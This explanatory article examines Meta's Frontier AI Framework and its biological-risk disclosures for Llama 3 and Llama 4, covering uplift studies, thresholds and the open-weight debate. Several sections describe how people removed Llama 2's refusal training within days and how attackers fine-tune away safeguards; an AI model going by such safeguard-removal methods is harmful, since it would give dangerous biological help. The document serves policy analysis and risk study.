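# Meta's open-weight Llama models and the dispute over biological risk

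## What did Meta promise in its Frontier AI Framework?

Llama is a family of large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and generate text in reply. The American technology company Meta released the models between February 2023 and April 2025. Llama is best known for its open weights. A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers. When a developer puts them online, anyone with enough computing power can run the model on their own machines and alter it by further training. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Meta released Llama's weights to set itself apart from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which generally keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to them.

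Meta moved to open release in stages. It offered the first Llama only to researchers who applied, but about a week later someone posted a copy on a file-sharing network. Starting with Llama 2 in July 2023, Meta let the public download the weights and use them commercially, under a licence that forbids certain uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, disputes Meta's description of the models as "open source" because of those restrictions. By July 2024, the largest downloadable Llama had 405 billion weights.

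A model that can teach a student biology might also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a dangerous user or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the developer has to judge the danger before release.

In May 2024, Meta and fifteen other companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. Each company was to name thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it would stay below them. If no mitigation could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments were voluntary, but they set a demanding standard for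 the thresholds: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta's accompanying announcement, linked the framework to the Seoul commitments and argued for open models, calling them "essential" to American leadership in innovation and national security.

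### From catastrophic outcome to release decision

Most companies that wrote such policies defined capability thresholds for biology, which are levels of skill in a model that call for stronger safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these as the most common kind and says that thresholds based on outcomes offer a way to link a model with the ultimate harm. Meta (2025) based its Framework on outcomes. It started from a list of catastrophes to prevent and worked backwards to what a model would have to contribute. The company argued that capabilities change quickly while the outcomes worth preventing do not, and that a capability alone is a poor sign of danger because people can use it for good or ill.

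An outcome had to meet four criteria to get on the list:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost, using existing tools.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the damage would come at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

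The Frontier AI Framework covers six outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in chemistry and biology, which Meta numbered CB 1 to CB 3. CB 1 is the spread of known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. CB 2 is the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people. CB 3 is the development by highly skilled people of high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities. The framework omits nuclear and radiological weapons, which several other companies included in theirs.

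Meta placed one or more threat scenarios under each outcome, describing how a particular kind of actor might use a model to bring it about. In one scenario under CB 1, a small cell of people with limited skill gains enough scientific and practical ability to carry out complex biological or chemical work. Meta then listed the capabilities a model would need to make the scenario possible, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to explain technical material to a layperson. It left out the detailed steps, saying it was still working out how to balance transparency with security.

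Each scenario covers only part of the route to a catastrophe, but a part that Meta considers essential. If a model does not enable someone to carry out that part, Meta concludes that nobody can use the model to cause the catastrophe. This conclusion holds only if the part really is essential, because Meta's test does not cover an attacker who finds a way around it. The test therefore depends heavily on the workshops in which Meta's staff and outside experts draw up the scenarios.

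Before training a model, Meta compares it with similar existing ones, its "reference class", to predict what it will be able to do. Testers then check the first checkpoint, a saved version of the partly trained model, for the enabling capabilities. If it performs too poorly on them, training continues and Meta typically repeats the tests near the end. If it performs well enough, testers examine whether it would enable the scenario itself. They may use red teaming, in which experts try to extract dangerous help from the model, or an uplift study, which compares people attempting a task with the model to a control group without it.

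Meta also promised to test the model in a form close to what an attacker would have, including software tools the attacker might add. It reserved the right to consider whether the attacker would still lack money, restricted materials or a laboratory. Once safeguards are in place, reviewers assess the remaining risk. A leadership team then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the release.

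### The three ratings

The result of all this is one of three ratings, each with its own rule.

| Rating | Meta's test | Rule | Access and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts, with protection against theft as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" |
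| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out | Do not release; bring the risk down to moderate | A core research team, with protection against theft |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release | Depends on the form of release |

Meta may therefore still release a model rated high risk if it adds safeguards and finds that the remaining risk is moderate. Its examples of safeguards were further training, filters against misuse, screening users against sanctions lists, blocking by location, and staged release. Filters and location blocks work when Meta runs the model itself, but someone who runs downloaded weights can leave them out. Meta did promise to assess risk under the intended form of release, including ways others might enhance the model. Read strictly, that promise means a safeguard that others can remove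 should count for little when Meta plans to publish the weights.

Meta can also lower a critical rating. When a model appears to unlock a scenario, Meta pauses development, reduces the risk as far as it can and convenes experts to look for other obstacles between the scenario and the catastrophe. If they find one, Meta adds it to the Framework as a new scenario and tests the model again, and the model can move down to high. If they find none, Meta does not develop the model further until it has adequate safeguards. This procedure is sensible because a model that removes one of several obstacles has not yet made the catastrophe possible, but it also allows Meta to change the threshold after a model has crossed it. Moving from critical to high permits more development but not release, so the important threshold for the public is the one between high and moderate, which depends on the meaning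 of "significant uplift".

### Uplift compared with what?

Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has only "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". The last item makes a large difference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that teams attempt 100 planning tasks under each of three conditions:

- with the internet alone, they succeed at 20;
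- with the internet and a rival company's existing model, they succeed at 34;
- with the internet and Meta's new model, they succeed at 36.

The new model raises the success rate by 16 percentage points compared with the internet alone, but by only 2 points compared with a control group that may use the rival's model. Under Meta's definition, the uplift is 2 points. With only 100 attempts in each group, chance could easily produce a 2-point gap, so the experimenters could not distinguish it from no effect. A 16-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

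Other companies chose different baselines. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that Anthropic's policy at the time compared what attackers could do with full access to its model against what they could do with online resources as of 2023. If the 20 successes in the example represent that baseline, Anthropic's method gives 16 additional successes, and the baseline stays at 20 however many models are released later.

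There is a reasonable case for Meta's baseline, which judges a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available. If an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model protects nobody and deprives everyone who would have put it to good use. But the baseline rises as more capable models are released. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that Meta and its rival keep overtaking each other by 2 points. Five releases after the rival's 34, teams succeed at 44 tasks, which is 24 more than with the internet alone, though no single release has shown an uplift of more than 2. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that the practice could weaken standards collectively over time.

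A closed rival model creates a further problem, because its owner can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off accounts. Meta can do none of this to someone who has downloaded the weights of its model. If the control group's version of the rival model refuses requests, the comparison captures part of that difference. If the researchers provide a version without safeguards, they will measure less uplift than a real attacker would gain. Meta did not specify which version the control group should have.

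### How much Meta left to judgement

Meta did not specify how many points of uplift are significant. In a footnote, it wrote that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Instead, experts deliberate and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment. The same applies to the earlier question of whether a model has enough of the enabling capabilities to deserve closer testing. Meta chooses its tests according to the model and the state of research rather than using a fixed set. It also promised to weigh benefits against risks for any model below the critical threshold, but acknowledged that measuring benefits involves subjective judgement.

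*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed five companies' frameworks, including Meta's, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or provided for estimating probabilities. The paper argues that a company should publish a number even if it is a guess, and revise it as knowledge improves. Meta would presumably reply that a poorly founded number gives false precision. That is a fair objection to publishing a guess, but the lack of a number creates a problem for the Seoul commitments, because an outsider cannot easily assess whether a model has breached a threshold when the threshold is the considered opinion of Meta's own executives.

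Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta came fourth with 21%. The median was 18%, and Anthropic had the top score of 34%. Meta did best of all on risk modelling, at 41%, because it published concrete scenarios and causal paths. It scored 15% on governance and 0% on internal audit. These scores measure what companies wrote, not how good their practices are or whether they follow them.

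### Early criticism of the wording

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that wanted binding rules, responded within days with *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025). It welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but criticized the definitions. It asked what "uniquely enable" meant, and whether a model would escape the critical rating if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same.

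In the appendix, Meta wrote that a model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under this definition, a second model with the same ability takes the first out of the critical category, as critics had feared. The definition is less clear about human experts. Meta's scenarios specify the attacker's skill, and experts being able to do something doesn't show that novices can, but the definition doesn't settle whether a model still qualifies if the novices could simply recruit an expert. Meta dropped the phrase "uniquely enables" in the framework's successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, where the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario.

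The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to have "all" of the enabling capabilities before it crossed a threshold, so strong help with one important step would not count. This is only partly right, because Meta used "all" to describe the first round of tests, which decides whether to look further. Its definition of a high rating covers a model that significantly improves performance on key tasks, and one key task might be enough. Still, a model that lacks some of the enabling capabilities may never undergo the uplift study that would show it gives strong help with a key task.

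Another weak point is the phrase "in the proposed deployment context" in the definition of critical risk. Meta could easily avoid ever having to stop development by proposing a narrower deployment, or safeguards so heavy that the model loses much of its usefulness. Either would still keep a dangerous model away from the public, which is much of the promise's purpose.

It is unclear which models the Framework covers. In the introduction, Meta applied it to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, as the Seoul commitments do, but in the appendix it defined frontier AI as models that "exceed" them. Under the appendix's definition, the Framework would not cover a Llama model that only matched the most advanced models.

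Finally, the Center for AI Policy complained that no American law obliged Meta to keep these promises. California has since passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own terms. As Stelling and colleagues noted, it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

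## What did Meta disclose about biological risk in Llama 3 and Llama 4?

In July 2024, half a year before it published the Framework, Meta reported an uplift study on biological and chemical weapons in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper that accompanied the 405-billion-weight Llama. For Llama 4, the first Llama it released after the Framework, Meta published two sentences on the subject and no results.

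### The Llama 3 uplift study

Meta put participants into teams of two. The teams it called low-skill had no formal training, while those it called moderate-skill had some formal training and practical experience in science or operations. Each team had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. The plan had to cover all the main stages and deal with obstacles such as restricted materials, laboratory work and the risk of detection.

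The control teams had only the internet, while the other teams also had a Llama 3 model, either the largest or a smaller one with 70 billion weights. Meta gave the model web search, the ability to run code, and a searchable library of several hundred relevant scientific papers. This was sensible because someone who downloads the weights can add similar tools, so testing the model without them would understate what that person could do.

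Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success. Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts usually score separately, then revise their scores after seeing their colleagues', to reduce the influence of any one expert with unusual views. Meta combined the scores for the different stages into one score for each plan.

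Meta found that the teams with Llama did not do significantly better than the teams with the internet alone. This held when it analyzed each model separately and when it analyzed chemical and biological scenarios separately. After checking the results with specialists, Meta concluded that there was a "low risk" that releasing Llama 3 would add to the danger from chemical and biological weapons. The comparison was stricter than the one Meta later wrote into the Framework, which also allows the control group to use existing AI models.

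### How much a null result can show

Meta reported that it had done a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, and that its sample was large enough. It didn't publish the number of participants, the size of effect it had planned to detect, the two groups' scores, the difference between those scores or any margin of error. The 62 volunteers mentioned in the paper took part in a separate study of cyberattacks, in which people from inside Meta tried hacking challenges first without Llama and then with it.

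Without the missing numbers, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the study ruled out a modest improvement or only a very large one. A finding of no significant uplift does not show that there was no uplift. As an invented example, suppose that experts mark the plans out of 100, that the marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, and that 30 teams work with the model and 30 without. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of about 11 points, but it would miss a true improvement of 5 points about three times in four. If half the teams worked on the biological scenarios, the improvement the study could detect as reliably for those scenarios alone would rise to about 16 points.

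"Significant" also means different things in the two documents. In the Llama 3 study it describes a statistical difference that chance is unlikely to explain, while in the Framework "significant uplift" means help that is large enough to matter. A small study can fail to find a statistically significant difference even when the uplift is large enough to matter.

The study's design limits the result in other ways. Participants planned for six hours rather than working with a model for months, and they never had to make their plans succeed in a laboratory. Meta later listed five chemical and biological threat scenarios in the Framework, and the study bears mainly on the first, in which a small group with limited skill acquires enough knowledge for complex work. In the second, such a group carries out difficult laboratory procedures consistently, which the study did not test. The other three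 concern highly skilled groups with ample resources, and the study did not test highly skilled people.

Meta's conclusion was not unusual for models of that period. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a survey of the evidence, also concluded that publicly available language models did not meaningfully help people plan an attack compared with the internet. It added that nobody had yet shown, in theory or by experiment, how better planning translates into a greater chance of real harm. Finding uplift in a planning study therefore doesn't establish that attacks have become much more likely. Models might also help in the laboratory even if a planning study finds no uplift.

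Meta did not report testing an altered Llama 3, such as one without its refusal training. It also did not say whether the model refused any of the teams' requests. If the model did refuse some, the study partly measured the effect of refusals, which someone with the weights can remove by further training.

### Two sentences on Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, two months after the Framework. It put the safety information in a model card, which Microsoft reproduces on the *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page of its AI model catalogue. Meta listed three "critical risks" in the card: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials; child safety; and cyberattacks.

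Meta wrote in the first of its two sentences on weapons that it had used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase malicious actors' ability to plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks. In the second, it mentioned additional red teaming and tests for violations of its content policies in this area. The heading also lists radiological, nuclear and explosive materials, but Meta described no separate test for any of them.

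For Llama 4, Meta gave no score, conclusion or risk rating (moderate, high or critical), and did not mention the Framework. It did not explain what the evaluations were, how many it ran, whether human participants took part or what it compared the model with. The Llama 3 study concerned the ability to "plan" attacks, while for Llama 4 Meta wrote "plan or carry out", so it may have begun to test for help with laboratory work, but the card doesn't give enough detail for readers to check.

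Meta's description of its red team is also inconclusive. It listed experts in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning and integrity, and multilingual content specialists, but no biologists or chemists. It did write that it consults subject-matter experts early and uses their advice to set the red team's goals. Meta also reported a "great emphasis" on making Llama 4 refuse fewer harmless requests, but didn't publish how often the model still complied with harmful ones. It had charted both kinds of error for Llama 3.

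Meta disclosed more about cyberattacks than about biology. It described how it had worked out which capabilities an attacker would need, and named the kinds of task it had tested. Its original wording, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, ends with a finding that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes", but Meta stated no such finding about biology.

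Meta has a good reason for some secrecy, because a detailed account of what a model gets right about pathogens could help an attacker. But that doesn't explain why it published neither a rating nor a one-sentence conclusion. Meta's rules allow it to release only models rated moderate, so outsiders can infer the rating if they assume Meta followed its rules, but they don't have the evidence for it.

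Meta did not fill this gap with a technical paper. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported in December 2025, eight months after the release, that Meta had not published one, and the European Open Source AI Index found only an introductory web page. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), whose title closely resembles that of the Llama 3 paper, is an independent compilation of public material and carries a note that it is not an official Meta publication. Meta had written in the Framework that it planned to keep sharing information about its evaluations through model cards and research papers. It gave much fuller accounts only with later models, beginning in 2026 with documents such as the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*.

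### Did the Framework apply to Llama 4?

Meta may have left the Framework out of the model card because it did not regard Llama 4 as frontier AI. Whether Llama 4 qualifies depends on whether one uses the definition in the Framework's introduction or the narrower one in its appendix, which excludes models that match but do not exceed the most advanced ones.

Meta called Llama 4 "industry-leading" on its product page, *Llama 4*. According to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*, Meta claimed that Maverick, a Llama 4 model, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on several tests. Maverick also ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on LMArena, where people compare the answers of different models and vote. That ranking is weak evidence, because Meta obtained the score with an "experimental chat" version, and critics accused it of gaming the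 comparison. If taken at face value, these claims put Maverick close to the most advanced models but not ahead of them, so it would meet the introduction's definition but not the appendix's.

Meta announced a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, at the same time but had not finished training it. The company claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. It had also used Behemoth's outputs to help train Maverick. The Framework governs development as well as release, so it might have applied to Behemoth in April 2025 even under the narrower definition.

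The introduction is probably the better guide to the Framework's scope, because Meta stated the scope there directly. Meta offered the appendix only as an aid to understanding and warned that experts disagree about how to define some of the terms. When Stanford's researchers asked companies to document how they had evaluated the risks of their main models, the material on Llama 4 consisted of a passage from the Framework about assessing residual risk. This suggests that Meta considered Llama 4 to be covered, though the passage describes a general procedure rather than what Meta did with this model.

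### How Meta compared with other companies

That material comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual ranking by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to a model's effects on society. The researchers asked each company to report on its own practices and compiled the information themselves for the six that did not. Meta submitted a report and scored 31 out of 100, down from 60 a year earlier. The average score fell from 58 to just under 41.

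Some of the indicators bear directly on the question of weapons:

| Indicator | Llama 4 score | Stanford CRFM's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risks considered during development | 1 | Meta listed them |
| Results of risk evaluations | 0 | Meta described a process but gave no results |
| Code and prompts for repeating the evaluations | 0 | No information |
| Outside bodies that tested the model before release | 0 | No information |
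| Measured effect of safeguards added in training | 0 | No information |
| Risk thresholds | 1 | Meta published them in the Framework |

Meta thus received a point for having thresholds and none for showing where Llama 4 stood in relation to them.

The fall from 60 to 31 exaggerates the change in Meta's behaviour, since Wan and colleagues substantially revised the indicators between the two editions. Most of the 100 points have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. Even the zero for risk evaluations isn't specific to biology, because a company earns that point by publishing measurements for the majority of the risks it lists. The index also rewards disclosure, so a company could get the point by publishing the results of a poor test and score nothing if it kept excellent tests private. The index does show that companies that release their models' weights aren't necessarily open about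 anything else. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared what eight companies had published about their biological evaluations. Ho and Berg counted ten for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. For Llama 4, they could establish only that Meta had done some evaluations, including red teaming. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay from the AI Lab Watch blog, also criticizes the lack of published results.

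Meta compared better in other respects. Ho and Berg found no published information about biological evaluations from xAI or from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which also release open weights. Like Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not stated what result on a particular test would count as dangerous. In mid-2025, only Anthropic explicitly reported an uplift study on its current models. By that measure, Meta's work on Llama 3 had been ahead of most of the industry, before the company pulled back with Llama 4.

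Ho and Berg relied on public documents, so they could judge what companies reported but not what the companies had done. They acknowledged that outsiders must largely take the companies' accounts on trust, and that fear of helping attackers may explain some of the gaps in reporting, though probably not all. They also doubted that the usual tests measure the right thing. Text-based studies, including the one on Llama 3, don't capture the hands-on skill people gain in a laboratory, which many sceptics regard as the main obstacle for amateurs.

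### An outside test of Llama 3.1

In the Framework, Meta argued that publishing weights lets other people assess a model for themselves. Brent and McKelvey (2025), two researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, assessed the largest Llama 3.1 model and reached a far more alarming conclusion than Meta had. For *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they held long dialogues with it, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a laboratory procedure for producing a live virus. They judged the guidance from all three accurate and concluded that such models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

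In a June 2025 working paper, Brent and McKelvey mainly disputed the belief that the need for hands-on skill protects the public. They argued that much of this skill can be broken into steps and put into words, which a model can supply. As evidence, they cited a Norwegian terrorist who taught himself difficult chemistry without scientific training. They also criticized safety tests for leaving out the help that models give to people who already have some skill. Meta's study of low- and moderate-skill teams covered this group only in part.

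The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Meta compared people who had Llama with people who had only the internet. Brent and McKelvey examined the accuracy of the answers and had no control group, so their dialogues can't show how much a model helps beyond a search engine. The Norwegian case even suggests that a model may add little, since the man learned from online sources before such models existed. The dialogues also didn't test whether a novice could follow the instructions or notice a mistake. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND paper, emphasizes what a person can do in a lab.

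The RAND paper is therefore weak evidence of uplift, but good evidence that Meta's null result doesn't prove Llama 3.1 lacked dangerous knowledge. The two closed models in the paper gave similar help, so its findings aren't specific to open models.

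## Do safeguards still work once the weights are public?

Brent and McKelvey got much the same help from Llama 3.1 as from two closed models, so the case against publishing weights doesn't depend on open models containing more dangerous knowledge. It depends on what a developer can do once someone starts to misuse one. Critics of open release argue roughly as follows:

1. Some present or future model could give substantial help to a person trying to make a biological weapon.
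2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards that stop the model from giving that help.
3. The developer cannot see who is doing this and cannot take the weights back.
4. At least one person who wants such help will eventually get the model, and the harm could be enormous and irreversible.
5. Developers should therefore not publish the weights of such a model, however well it behaves on the day of release.

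In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues drew a softer conclusion. They would withhold a model that materially helps people develop biological weapons only if its risks outweigh its benefits, and they allowed that a developer might publish it later, once society has better defences. Hardly anyone disputes the third premise. People disagree about whether the first is true yet, whether the second has exceptions, and whether one more release matters when similar models are already available.

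### What the developer still controls

| Safeguard | On the developer's own servers | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer can strengthen it at any time | Others can train it away |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them alongside the model | Users can leave them out |
| Account monitoring | The developer can spot misuse and ban the user | The developer cannot see private use |
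| Withdrawal of a faulty model | Ends everyone's access | Existing copies keep working |
| Removal of hazardous training data | The model lacks the knowledge | The model lacks it until someone supplies it |

Refusal training and the removal of training data are the only safeguards that shape the weights, so only they reach someone who downloads the model. The developer controls neither after release. The developer also loses the ability to monitor use, though Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) noted a partial exception in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Many people use open models through hosting companies, which know what they are running and could help a developer watch for misuse. But someone planning an attack can avoid those companies by running the model on private machines, and can ignore the licence just as easily.

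Closed models don't offer perfect protection either. People trick them into answering forbidden questions, and some companies let customers retrain them, which can weaken the refusals. But the owners of closed models can still do something about these problems once they discover them.

### The Llama 2 experiment

Within two days of Llama 2's release in July 2023, users had published a version that no longer refused requests. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, studied how such a version might help an attacker. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, and gave them one to three hours to find out how to obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. They chose that virus because widespread immunity to its modern descendants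 makes a new pandemic from it unlikely.

Participants played terrorists who were open about their intentions. They questioned two copies of the largest Llama 2, one as Meta had released it and one with its refusals removed, and could also search the web. Meta's version almost always refused, while the altered version nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found the altered version much more useful. Nobody gathered everything needed to obtain the virus, though one person came very close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the means to acquire pandemic viruses "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were.

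The experiment had no control group with only the internet, so nobody can tell how much participants learned from Llama that they wouldn't have found anyway. The researchers replied that they never claimed the information was unattainable elsewhere. They argued that models make it quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The study is weak evidence for the first premise but good evidence for the second, because the altered model answered questions that the original refused.

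### The marginal-risk reply

Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 that included one researcher from Meta, extended the objection about the missing control group to warnings about open models in general. They argued that anyone who gives such a warning should show the marginal risk, after first establishing how much danger exists without open models and how well society already defends against it. They examined seven analyses of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. In the Llama 2 study they found no evidence of marginal risk. They concluded that nobody had demonstrated the danger, not that it was absent. By the same method, they found considerable marginal risk in open image generators, which people were already using to make sexual images of others without consent.

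Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, similarly argued in a July 2024 open letter that the starting point should be whether a model helps more than a search engine does. Seven months later, Meta's Framework added existing AI models to the comparison.

OpenAI measured marginal risk before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing power. They removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as good at biology as they could make it. Then they compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger threshold, and with open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

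The results show that testing only the released version can mislead. On one set of written questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts. The altered version still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it did worse than o3 on all but one and matched or slightly beat the best open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company concluded that an attacker could not raise the model to the High level and that releasing it would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and it published the weights.

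Meta could have done the same for Llama 3 and Llama 4, but reported no such test for either. The method has limits. Wallace and colleagues used written tests, which don't measure what a person could do in a laboratory. They didn't retrain the rival models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. A test before release also can't cover the training methods and tools that attackers will have two years later, when the weights will still be in circulation.

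By late 2026, the most capable downloadable models were Chinese, which strengthens the marginal-risk reply for an American company with a weaker model. But a model can rank lower overall and still be better at biology. To rely on the reply, Meta would have to compare altered versions of its own and rival models on the same biological tests. It can't look up the rivals' results, because in 2025 Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

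The first company to publish a model with a new level of biological capability cannot defend the release by saying that others have already published similar models.

### Can novices do the laboratory work?

Until recently, only a few very small laboratory experiments had tested whether AI help enables beginners to carry out biological work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and had no human guidance.

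Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial had too few successes to be conclusive. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures gave some hints of uplift. At keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI help lowered the chance, to 2.62. Both groups rated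 YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Nobody in the trial used Llama or any other open model, but the researchers had the companies' safety filters switched off, so the conditions were closer to what someone with downloaded weights would have than to what an ordinary customer gets. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, didn't have to obtain materials.

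The result may mean that beginners lack hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge, which no chatbot can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another cause. Before any work by hand, one task required participants to choose suitable DNA fragments on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. The reanalysis found that many of them had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones, and that only 29 had both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

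So poor advice on a paper exercise, as well as poor manual skill, seems to have held people back. Rodriguez and colleagues, at RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. The 41% probably overestimates how well everyone else would have done with better advice, because people who chose the right fragments may already have been more capable. Still, the figure weakens the case for treating the 2025 result as reassurance about current models. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

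The uplift is much clearer on computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that beginners with AI answered over 17% of difficult biology questions correctly, against about 5% for those with only the internet. The share of correct answers rose by a factor of about three and a half; their headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Models can also increasingly do such work without a beginner's involvement. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, AI agents outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory tasks.

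### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves what it has learned in place, so others can undo the refusals with further training. If the model never learned the hazardous material, they must teach it from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on text from which they had removed documents related to hazardous biology. Their strictest filter discarded 8 to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did far worse than an unfiltered one on questions about hazardous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

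The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) from relevant scientific papers. Attackers typically need no more than a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after the main training.

However, when O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage much as an unfiltered model could. A second safeguard prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood retraining and supplied passages together. They pointed out that a person who can find the right papers needs the model less. That is only partly reassuring, since a beginner may well find a paper but not understand it.

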